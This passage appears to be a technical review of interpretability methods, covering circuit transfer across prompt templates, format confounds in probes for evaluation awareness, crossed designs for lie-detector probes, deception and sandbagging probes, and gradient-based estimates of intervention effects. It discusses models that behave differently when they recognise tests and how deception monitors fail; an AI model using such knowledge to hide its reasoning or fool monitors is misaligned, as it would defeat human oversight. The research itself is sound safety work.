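To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model copies from the prompt or recalls a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and overlap was 0.21 between rules compared with 0.79 within a rule.

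A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over between bands. But complete circuits were not always interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, the copying circuits found using rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while those found using more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

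The copying study undermines the inference that different connections mean different mechanisms, but it does not directly contradict Wu and colleagues. They varied the arrangement of the sequence, while the copying study kept the arrangement fixed and varied the frequency of the words. Noise in the search is also unlikely to explain the two groups of agreement templates that Wu and colleagues found, because circuits within a template were so similar.

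Other work gives further reasons for caution about overlap:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one task can have several circuits with little in common, each of which supports the behaviour.
- *Query Circuits* (2025) describes an indirect-object sentence for which the search failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small. Searching on paraphrases produced small circuits that did reproduce the model's behaviour on the original sentence.
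- Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared versions of a model that writes steps of proofs. The overlap between their selected attention heads (units that move information between positions) was high when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, and much lower when ties were broken at random.

### Testing a circuit on another template

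A more direct test is to find a circuit on one template and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants change the order of the names or switch from active to passive. Others add a third person or replace "Mary" with "Person X". For variants A and B, they calculated

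shortfall = faithfulness on B of the circuit from B − faithfulness on B of the circuit from A

and counted a failure to transfer if the shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
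|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for one task. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, or the two mechanisms may overlap only partly.

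Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither. The dispute over templates is about whether a second frame requires computations that the first circuit lacks. Transfer tests this by running the first circuit on the second frame, whereas overlap also counts connections that could be swapped for others without changing the output.

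In one set of variants, circuits that overlapped less did transfer less well. On prompts listing eight objects in boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for these two positions had an overlap of 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions.

Wu and colleagues give one example of a failed transfer between agreement templates. They used the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on "The teachers the parent". The full model's score on the second sentence, the probability of correct verbs minus that of incorrect ones, was 0.12. With the first sentence's circuit it was −0.22, so the circuit favoured the wrong verbs. When they used the second sentence's circuit on the first sentence, the score fell only from 0.35 to 0.26. A single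 pair is not enough to tell how common such failures are.

Differences between circuits can also accompany differences in performance. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun ranked the model's connections by importance for each combination of lengths, and the rankings fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number. In some cases, swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Sun compared rankings and did not test transfer, so the link between circuits and accuracy is a correlation.

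### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

Changing a prompt is especially informative when the proposed algorithm predicts a particular mistake. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) devised such prompts for the indirect-object task. One adds "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives away the drink. Both names occur twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has no answer left. Another prompt mentions Mary a third time, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John".

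Rai and colleagues tested a variant of the first kind, in which Mary talks on the phone before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from about 99% on the standard prompts to 68%, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.8% and 100%. Discarding repeated names cannot alone explain the larger models' scores, so they must use something else, at least on these prompts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the published circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. These failures are a problem even where the full model gives the right answer, because the circuit is supposed to explain how the model arrives at that answer.

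Later, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the circuit for each prompt separately, using 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, these circuits clustered into families in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. An attention head that copies the right name to the output could play the same overall role in different templates while carrying different internal signals. So whether two prompts use "the same mechanism" depends partly on how detailed a description the researcher wants. The study did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another.

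### Searching on several templates at once

Using many templates is better under the variance formula, but pooling them in a search for a circuit can hide the differences between them. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B by building a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about objects in boxes. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit.

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
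|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other's task. 28% of the mixed circuit's connections were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the boxes circuit. A circuit found on 50 agreement templates could likewise be faithful on average and still combine several mechanisms. Testing it on new sentences from the same 50 templates would not reveal this. To learn whether a circuit works on new templates, researchers have to leave whole templates out of the search and test the circuit on those.

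Rai and colleagues propose a method that scores how much each connection matters for each example, groups examples with similar scores, and then finds one circuit per group. The grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

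## When the property under study varies together with something else

Testing a feature on new templates does not rule out a confound that all of them share. Subtracting matched sentences does not remove anything that always changes along with the property, and a probe can use it just as well as the property. The usual remedy is a crossed design, which includes every combination of the property and the suspected confound. Two lines of research from 2026 show how much a crossed design can change a result. In research on whether models recognise tests, natural text contained the confound. In research on lying, much of it came from instructions that researchers had written to produce honest and dishonest examples.

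### Benchmark questions and real chats

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests would be misleading, and the model may not mention that it has recognised one. Researchers therefore look for this recognition in the model's activations. During safety tests, some also suppress the direction they find, so it matters what that direction represents.

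Researchers often train a linear probe to separate benchmark questions, labelled "evaluation", from chats with real users, labelled "deployment". Many benchmark questions have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and most chats do not, so a probe can get every example right by detecting the layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the two missing combinations. The usual pair consisted of questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For deployment text in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For evaluation text in conversational format, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues. The table shows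 the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation from activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | Dialogue test items (evaluation) | Chats (deployment) | Chats rewritten as benchmark items (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

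The first probe's classifications depended almost entirely on layout. Length probably doesn't explain its mistakes, because Devbunova had chosen chats that matched the benchmark questions in length. Tone probably doesn't either, because when DeepSeek rewrote the chats in an academic style but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

A little algebra shows why the usual data could not prevent this. Let C be 1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, let F be 1 for benchmark format and −1 for chat format, and suppose that a probe's score is

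score = aC + bF

In the usual training data, C and F are always equal, so the scores are a + b for benchmark questions and −(a + b) for chats. These data determine only the sum a + b, so a probe with a = 1 and b = 0 fits them as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1. A rewritten chat gets the score b − a and a dialogue item gets a − b, so the first probe makes both errors because b is larger than a. When the training data contain all four groups in equal numbers, the format terms cancel, and the average score is a for evaluation and −a for deployment. A probe that relied only on format would then get half of the training examples wrong.

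### What the improved probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that training on all four groups let the probe learn the context. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the test prompts were a held-out fifth of the same four groups. All of the deployment text, and none of the evaluation text, came from ShareGPT. Among the prompts in benchmark format, the probe could have distinguished DeepSeek's multiple-choice questions from the original benchmark items by style. Among the conversational prompts, it could have distinguished lines of dialogue from requests to ChatGPT. The dialogue lines were also shorter than the chats, so length was still a confound there.

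The perfect score on the dialogue items is particularly weak evidence that the probe detects evaluation. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue and treats it as an approximation. An opening line contains little to suggest a test, so the probe may have recognised MuTual instead. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers compiled these harmful requests to test models' safety. This failure is not conclusive, because the prompts resemble real misuse, but it occurred on sources outside the training data.

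A stricter test would leave whole sources out of training, just as a test of a circuit should leave out whole templates. Having DeepSeek rewrite benchmark questions as chats would also help, so that its style appears under both labels.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 32 open models to classify Devbunova's prompts directly, without a probe. The best model reached an AUC of only 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Devbunova probed, fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both recognised benchmark questions as tests but also took nearly all the rewritten chats for tests. The gap between these scores and the probe's near-perfect ones is what one would expect if the probe had learned the sources, but it does not prove this, because activations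 can contain information that a model doesn't use in its answers.

Reliance on format may decrease as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models classify prompts and explain their reasoning, then used another model to sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the layout or artificial-looking details such as mock website names. In the two largest models, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the prompt's purpose or recall of known benchmarks. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and even the largest models here were small by current standards.

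### When the model itself goes by format

If a model treats multiple-choice questions as tests, it may well do the same with a chat rewritten in that format. A probe that classifies the rewritten chat as evaluation misidentifies the text's origin but could still be detecting what the model has inferred. Devbunova's labels can't be used to check this, because they describe the text and not the model's reaction to it.

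In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) labelled when a model takes a prompt for a test by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer in those cases, without discussing this in its reasoning. When they didn't tell the model whether it was in a test, it added the sign to 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts, although both are test sets. It also added the sign to 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats. A prompt's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether this model takes it for a test. When the instructions said that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every test set they tried, so the sign is not just a reaction to format.

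Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations, using ten probes built on the original model. Four of these were differences in means between contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Their median AUCs over four test sets were 0.45 to 0.56, about chance. The best of the ten, built from passages where the original model mentioned a test in its reasoning, had a median of 0.661.

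One of the four contrastive directions scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without that check, the result would have looked like a success. These results come from one specially trained model, which may represent tests differently from ordinary models.

### Matched prompts and unmatched test sets

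Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, got better results from the same kind of direction. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested an evaluation or ordinary use. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated WildChat prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

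Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction found from matched pairs, but they acknowledge that the prompts they tested it on still differ in topic, style and length. A direction only slightly related to style could separate two sets of prompts that differ greatly in style. Donnelly and colleagues made their predictions within one test set at a time, where differences between sources could not help, and this may be why their scores were so much lower.

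Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how easily the two kinds of prompt in one widely used test set can be told apart. The set contains 400 prompts, some artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation and the others real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. The word "choices" predicted a test question, and "write" predicted a user request.

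Noël also varied the contrasting prompts. He combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 directions for each model, all built around identical tasks. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 when the framings differed. The framing therefore determined much of what the direction represented, even though every pair was matched.

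This undermines comparisons between models. In four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in probe scores. Scores rose with model size for 21 of the 36 framings and fell for the other 15, so a researcher who used only one framing could have reported either trend. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size, but Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models and found irregular or inverse trends within families. The correlations from both studies lie within the range that Noël got by changing the framing.

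As a further control, Noël took Manek's pairs and randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation. The resulting directions had no consistent meaning, yet they scored 70% to 116% as high as the published directions, partly because the score is the largest distance from an AUC of 0.5 at any layer, which is above zero even by chance. Noël concludes that these scores are weak evidence that models represent evaluation, but does not conclude that models fail to represent it.

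More test prompts would not solve the problem. Noël estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between models, at 0.018 for a single framing. Reliability would rise to 0.021 with unlimited test prompts and to 0.541 with unlimited framings. Framings play the same role here as templates do in the variance formula for bias scores.

### Lie detectors and their training data

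A probe for lying may instead detect something that varies together with lying. A false statement is often less probable than a true one, and a model that lies is often following an instruction to do so. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work that differ mainly in their training data.

The researchers needed false statements that the models had produced themselves, so they wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered 1,486 questions twice each, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. For example, the assistant affirms that the 1969 Moon landing was real and the conspiracy theorist denies it. This gave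 8,916 responses, and one researcher reviewed the questions and answers by hand.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, since a model playing a flat-earther is not obviously lying. They chose it because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by this standard, though it may be tracking something real.

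Every true answer comes after the assistant's instructions and every false one after a character's, so a probe could separate them by the instructions alone. To remove this confound, the researchers made a second version in which both answers come after the character's instructions. This version has two new confounds, because the true answer is now less probable than the false one and disobeys the instruction to play the character.

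Three smaller test sets were meant to find out which rivals a probe follows:

- **Likelihood.** The model reads a long quiz in which false answers earn points and most of the recorded answers are false. By the last question, the false answer is more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The instructions describe Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and state that the answer need not agree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief.
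- **Compliance.** The instructions require a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

On each test, a probe for truth should score near 1 and a probe for the rival property near 0. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the eight earlier probes appears in two versions, with and without chat formatting.

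| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat answers | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
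| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

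Most of the earlier probes look good with separate prompts. Under the shared prompt, the score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. The score of the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt hardly changed. Its training data kept the instructions constant, so it could not have learned to rely on them. It also scored 0.93 and 0.96 in the two Gemma models under the shared prompt.

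The researchers checked whether the drop came only from inserting answers that the model would not have written. When they put both answers after the ordinary assistant's instructions instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99. Inserted text alone therefore does not explain the probe's failure, which depended on whether truth agreed with or conflicted with the rest of the context.

All the earlier probes except one scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and most scored close to 0. The exception, based on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.96 but does badly on almost every other test, so that score isn't evidence that it is a good probe. In the two sets of facts with contrasting instructions, the reply is a true statement whether the instruction is to be honest or dishonest. It therefore obeys the first instruction and disobeys the second, which makes honesty and obedience nearly indistinguishable.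 The probes based on these sets leave out the last few tokens of each statement, which may weaken the link between honesty and obedience but probably doesn't remove it.

It is less certain that these three rivals caused the failures under the shared prompt. The probe trained on answers to the same prompt scored 0.03 for compliance but 0.90 under the shared prompt, where truth also conflicts with an instruction. The model may represent putting a number in brackets and playing a flat-earther as different kinds of obedience. A probe can also combine truth with obedience, as in the formula for context and format, and which one determines its score may depend on how strongly each varies in the test.

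### Crossing truth with obedience in training

Von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe by adding examples in which an instruction conflicts with the facts to the true and false statements. In one, the model is told to "always answer with No" and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as answers, labeled by the facts, so the true answer disobeys the instruction and is also very improbable. The other examples have no such conflict, so neither obedience nor likelihood reliably predicts the label across the training data.

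The new probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are expected, because its training data had broken those links. Its results on the characters are better evidence. It scored at least 0.90 on average in all three models, with both separate and shared prompts, and no other probe did. When the researchers used only the original two topics, cities and Spanish translations, adding the conflicting examples still raised the shared-prompt score in Llama from 0.89 to 0.98. The improvement therefore came from the conflicting examples, not from a wider range of facts.

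The averages obscure some low scores. In every model, the lowest-scoring character was fictional. In Gemma 3, a Harry Potter wizard scored only 0.69 under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about them are hard to separate from facts about the real world.

### Is there one deception feature?

If one direction represented deception, different ways of instructing a model to deceive should produce roughly the same probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements that followed, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens.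 In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

Some of the pairs described a specific kind of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment or lying under pressure, and others reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, which could explain the large share. But the statement is the same under both instructions, so the direction can also contain anything else that differs between the instructions, including their tone or the character they describe. The percentage alone can't separate these explanations, and it would be smaller for a less varied set of instructions.

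They tested the first explanation on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, worded differently from the training instructions. The probe for the matching kind was among the best three in eight cases, and it beat a probe with general instructions in 12. This suggests that the probes pick up something about particular kinds of deception, though not consistently. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were highly correlated, so the 16 pairs probably do not correspond to 16 separate features.

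On ten existing sets of deceptive and honest responses, the general instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best pair separately for each set raised the average to 0.797. This last figure is too optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the pairs. The best pair on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so chance explains only part of the advantage.

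A direction from one pair of instructions therefore does not show that researchers have found *the* deception feature, because another reasonable pair may produce a direction that works on different examples. The model could have several deception features, or it could have one that each pair of instructions mixes with different confounds. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to build directions from many pairs and test them on examples where truth, obedience and the type of deception vary independently.

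The choice of scenarios also matters. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the two about insider trading, and 0.606 on the one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They then trained probes on those three datasets using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and these probes scored 0.87 to 0.95. Those directions therefore contained the information needed for the new datasets, but training on role-play had led the first probe to rely on other directions, which seem to represent surface details of the scenarios.

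### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Crossing truth with its rivals requires more combinations with each rival added. If truth and three rivals can each take two values, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to fill. Test sets that only oppose truth to a rival need fewer, which is why von Klinski and colleagues could build three of them fairly easily. But a test that opposes truth to several rivals at once, as the shared prompt does, cannot show which rival a probe follows. Even the compliance test may have this problem, because an answer in the required brackets may also be more probable. However, two probes scored perfectly in the likelihood column but 0.11 and 0.14 in the compliance column, so likelihood alone can't explain their failure.

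Some combinations of properties hardly exist in natural text. Real users seldom phrase requests as benchmark questions, so Devbunova had to use a language model to write them, and the model's style became another possible confound.

Other methods try to reduce confounds without identifying them first. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples for each of their 100 directions and judge which directions looked general enough to carry over to new settings. A probe restricted to those directions improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading sets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a small Llama model answer questions as various characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, then restricted their probes to the three directions along which the characters differed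 most. This improved transfer between most pairs of deception datasets, although some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on. A similar method worked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Mahadik and Skapars replicated their main results in an 8-billion-parameter model, but neither paper's method has a track record in large models yet.

A crossed design controls only for the confounds its designer suspected. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. It also perfectly separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones when the prompts differed, but it scored 0.17 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that further confounds remain, but they have not identified the one responsible.

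## Why a feature that tracks a property may not control it

Even if a crossed design removes every confound, the feature a search finds may have no effect on what the model writes. Discovery scores measure only how the feature's activity varies with the text or the model's answer.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each latent helps predict the answer's probability, allowing for correlations between latents. It selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

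They picked this case after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required their selection method to have beaten FDFI on the task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is. The effect was also smaller on other prompts. For "Most people in Lebanon speak", ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462.

### Directions that the prompts never explore

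Suppose a researcher records the activations and outputs for n prompts. The differences between the activations span at most n − 1 dimensions. The activations do not vary along any direction orthogonal to all of these differences, so the data contain no information about how the output would respond to a change in that direction. Steering and ablation usually move the activation partly along such directions.

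In symbols, let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the observed activations, and let F be the function by which the rest of the model turns an activation into an output, such as the log-probability of an answer. Take any vector z for which z·(xᵢ − x₁) = 0 for every prompt, and define

G(x) = F(x) + z·(x − x₁)

G and F give the same output on every observed prompt, so every correlation, difference in means and probe weight is the same whichever one the model computes. But steering by adding a vector u changes the output by u·z more under G than under F. If part of u lies outside the observed directions, a suitable z can make this difference any number, positive or negative. Guo and colleagues call this non-identification, because the observations do not determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

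In a toy example, each activation has two entries, a and b. Three prompts have the activations (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2), so b is always 2. The table compares three functions that fit these prompts equally well.

| Activation (a, b) | F = a | G = a + 5(b − 2) | K = a − 5(b − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), observed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2), observed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 2), observed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (2.6, 2.8), steered | 2.6 | 6.6 | −1.4 |

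Consider a latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its scores on the three prompts are 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, which correlate perfectly with the output, so its discovery score is perfect under F, G and K. The last row shows the effect of adding this direction to the second prompt's activation. The output rises by 0.6 under F and by 4.6 under G, but falls by 3.4 under K.

Templates make the problem worse because their sentences often begin with the same words. In "The capital of Turkey is" and "The capital of Lebanon is", the activations at "capital" and "of" depend only on the words up to that point, so they are identical in both sentences. The proof joins the activations at all positions into one long vector, and the entries for those two positions are constant. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries per position, so each shared token adds 3,584 unseen directions, no matter how many countries fill the slot.

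Varied natural text avoids the constant positions, but a thousand prompts still span at most 999 directions, fewer than a single position has in this model. Even if the prompts spanned every direction, they would not show whether the feature controls the property, because two curved functions can pass through the same points with different slopes.

### Estimating an effect from gradients

A researcher who has the model's weights doesn't have to infer F from its outputs. The gradient of F at an activation, written ∇F, lists how fast the output changes with each entry. A backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train models, gives all these slopes for a prompt at once. If an intervention adds the vector Δ(h) to the activation h, its estimated effect is

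α = average over prompts of Δ(h)·∇F(h)

Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution. The same calculation for patching is called attribution patching. In the toy example, the gradient is (1, 0) for F and (1, 5) for G, so a single prompt is enough to tell them apart. On the Turkey prompt, the gradient predicted that the answer's log-probability would change by 0.012 standard deviations for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd-ranked one. The actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

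α is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats F as a straight line near each activation. This works for small changes and may fail for large ones.

### Three reasons a probe's prediction can be wrong

A discovery score ranks latents without predicting how much an intervention will change the output. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the output from a latent's score at the last token. Multiplying the line's slope by the average change that the intervention makes to this score gives the probe's prediction, ρ. They proved that

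ρ − α = S + C − E

**S, the Stein residual,** is the slope of the fitted line minus the average slope of F at the prompts. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability near 0 after singular subjects and near 1 after plural ones. The line fitted to the two groups is steep, but a small change to any one sentence's score barely changes the output. The fitted line can also be too shallow. If half the prompts have a score of −1 and half a score of 1, and the output is the cube of the score, the line has a slope of 1 while the curve has a slope of 3 at both points, so S is −2.

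**C, the omitted-variable term,** arises when the score varies with something that the intervention doesn't change. Suppose two latents are always equally active on plural subjects, but the model uses only the second to choose the verb. The first predicts the verb perfectly, but steering it does not change the verb. The omitted variable can also be at another token position. If a latent is active at "authors" and never at the last token, a probe on the last token predicts that ablating it will have no effect, regardless of the actual effect.

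**E, the edit-gradient covariance,** arises when an intervention changes some prompts more than others and the output is more sensitive on those prompts. This often happens with ablation, which removes the most where the latent is most active. Suppose the score is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is one quarter of the squared score. Ablation changes the score by 0 on the first half and −2 on the second, an average of −1. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5, so the probe predicts an effect of −0.5. The curve's slope is 0 at a score of 0 and 1 at a score of 2, so the first-order effect is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so E is zero.

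In this last example, the probe gives the correct effect for full ablation, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The gradient overstates the change because the curve flattens on the way to zero. The formula explains how a probe differs from the first-order effect, which is not always the effect a researcher observes.

### Predictions against real interventions

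Guo and colleagues therefore compared both predictions with real interventions in four models, using one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included capitals, antonyms, arithmetic and the indirect-object task. They ablated FDFI's selected latents one at a time, on prompts held out from the selection. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign when the ablation had any effect, and the average size of its error in standard deviations of the log-probability.

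| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Error, gradient | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign rates look worse than guessing mostly because the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as a miss. A fairer probe averages the latent's score over all positions. This change reduced the share of latents with a predicted effect of zero from 9–53%, depending on the model, to at most 2%. But the new predictions still had the opposite sign to α for 16–54% of latents, and α was typically only 6–30% as large as predicted.

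The researchers steered with the latents that had the steepest fitted lines. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect, while α matched it almost exactly. This match is unsurprising because the steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. In a harder test, the researchers added each latent's maximum observed activation, and the gradient still gave the right sign for 93% to 98% of latents. At five times that strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most of the latents that FDFI had selected.

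The choice of score also affects which latents a researcher would pick. When steering added one maximum activation, α ranked the latent with the largest steering response first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. FDFI did so in three and the probe's slope in one, compared with about three expected from random choice. At five times the steering strength, α ranked that latent first in only five.

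The researchers also used each score to choose sets of up to ten latents to ablate. On held-out prompts, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 cases, and than those chosen by difference in means in 24. The gradient sets also had larger effects than FDFI's on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because gradient selection is meant to produce a large effect on the answer's probability, which is not always what a researcher wants.

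### How much the proof assumes

Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each evaluation group had at most eleven prompts and thus at most ten observed directions. They report that typically more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside these directions. This was almost unavoidable with so few directions and hundreds or thousands of entries per position. A larger and more varied set of prompts would leave less of the vector outside the observed directions.

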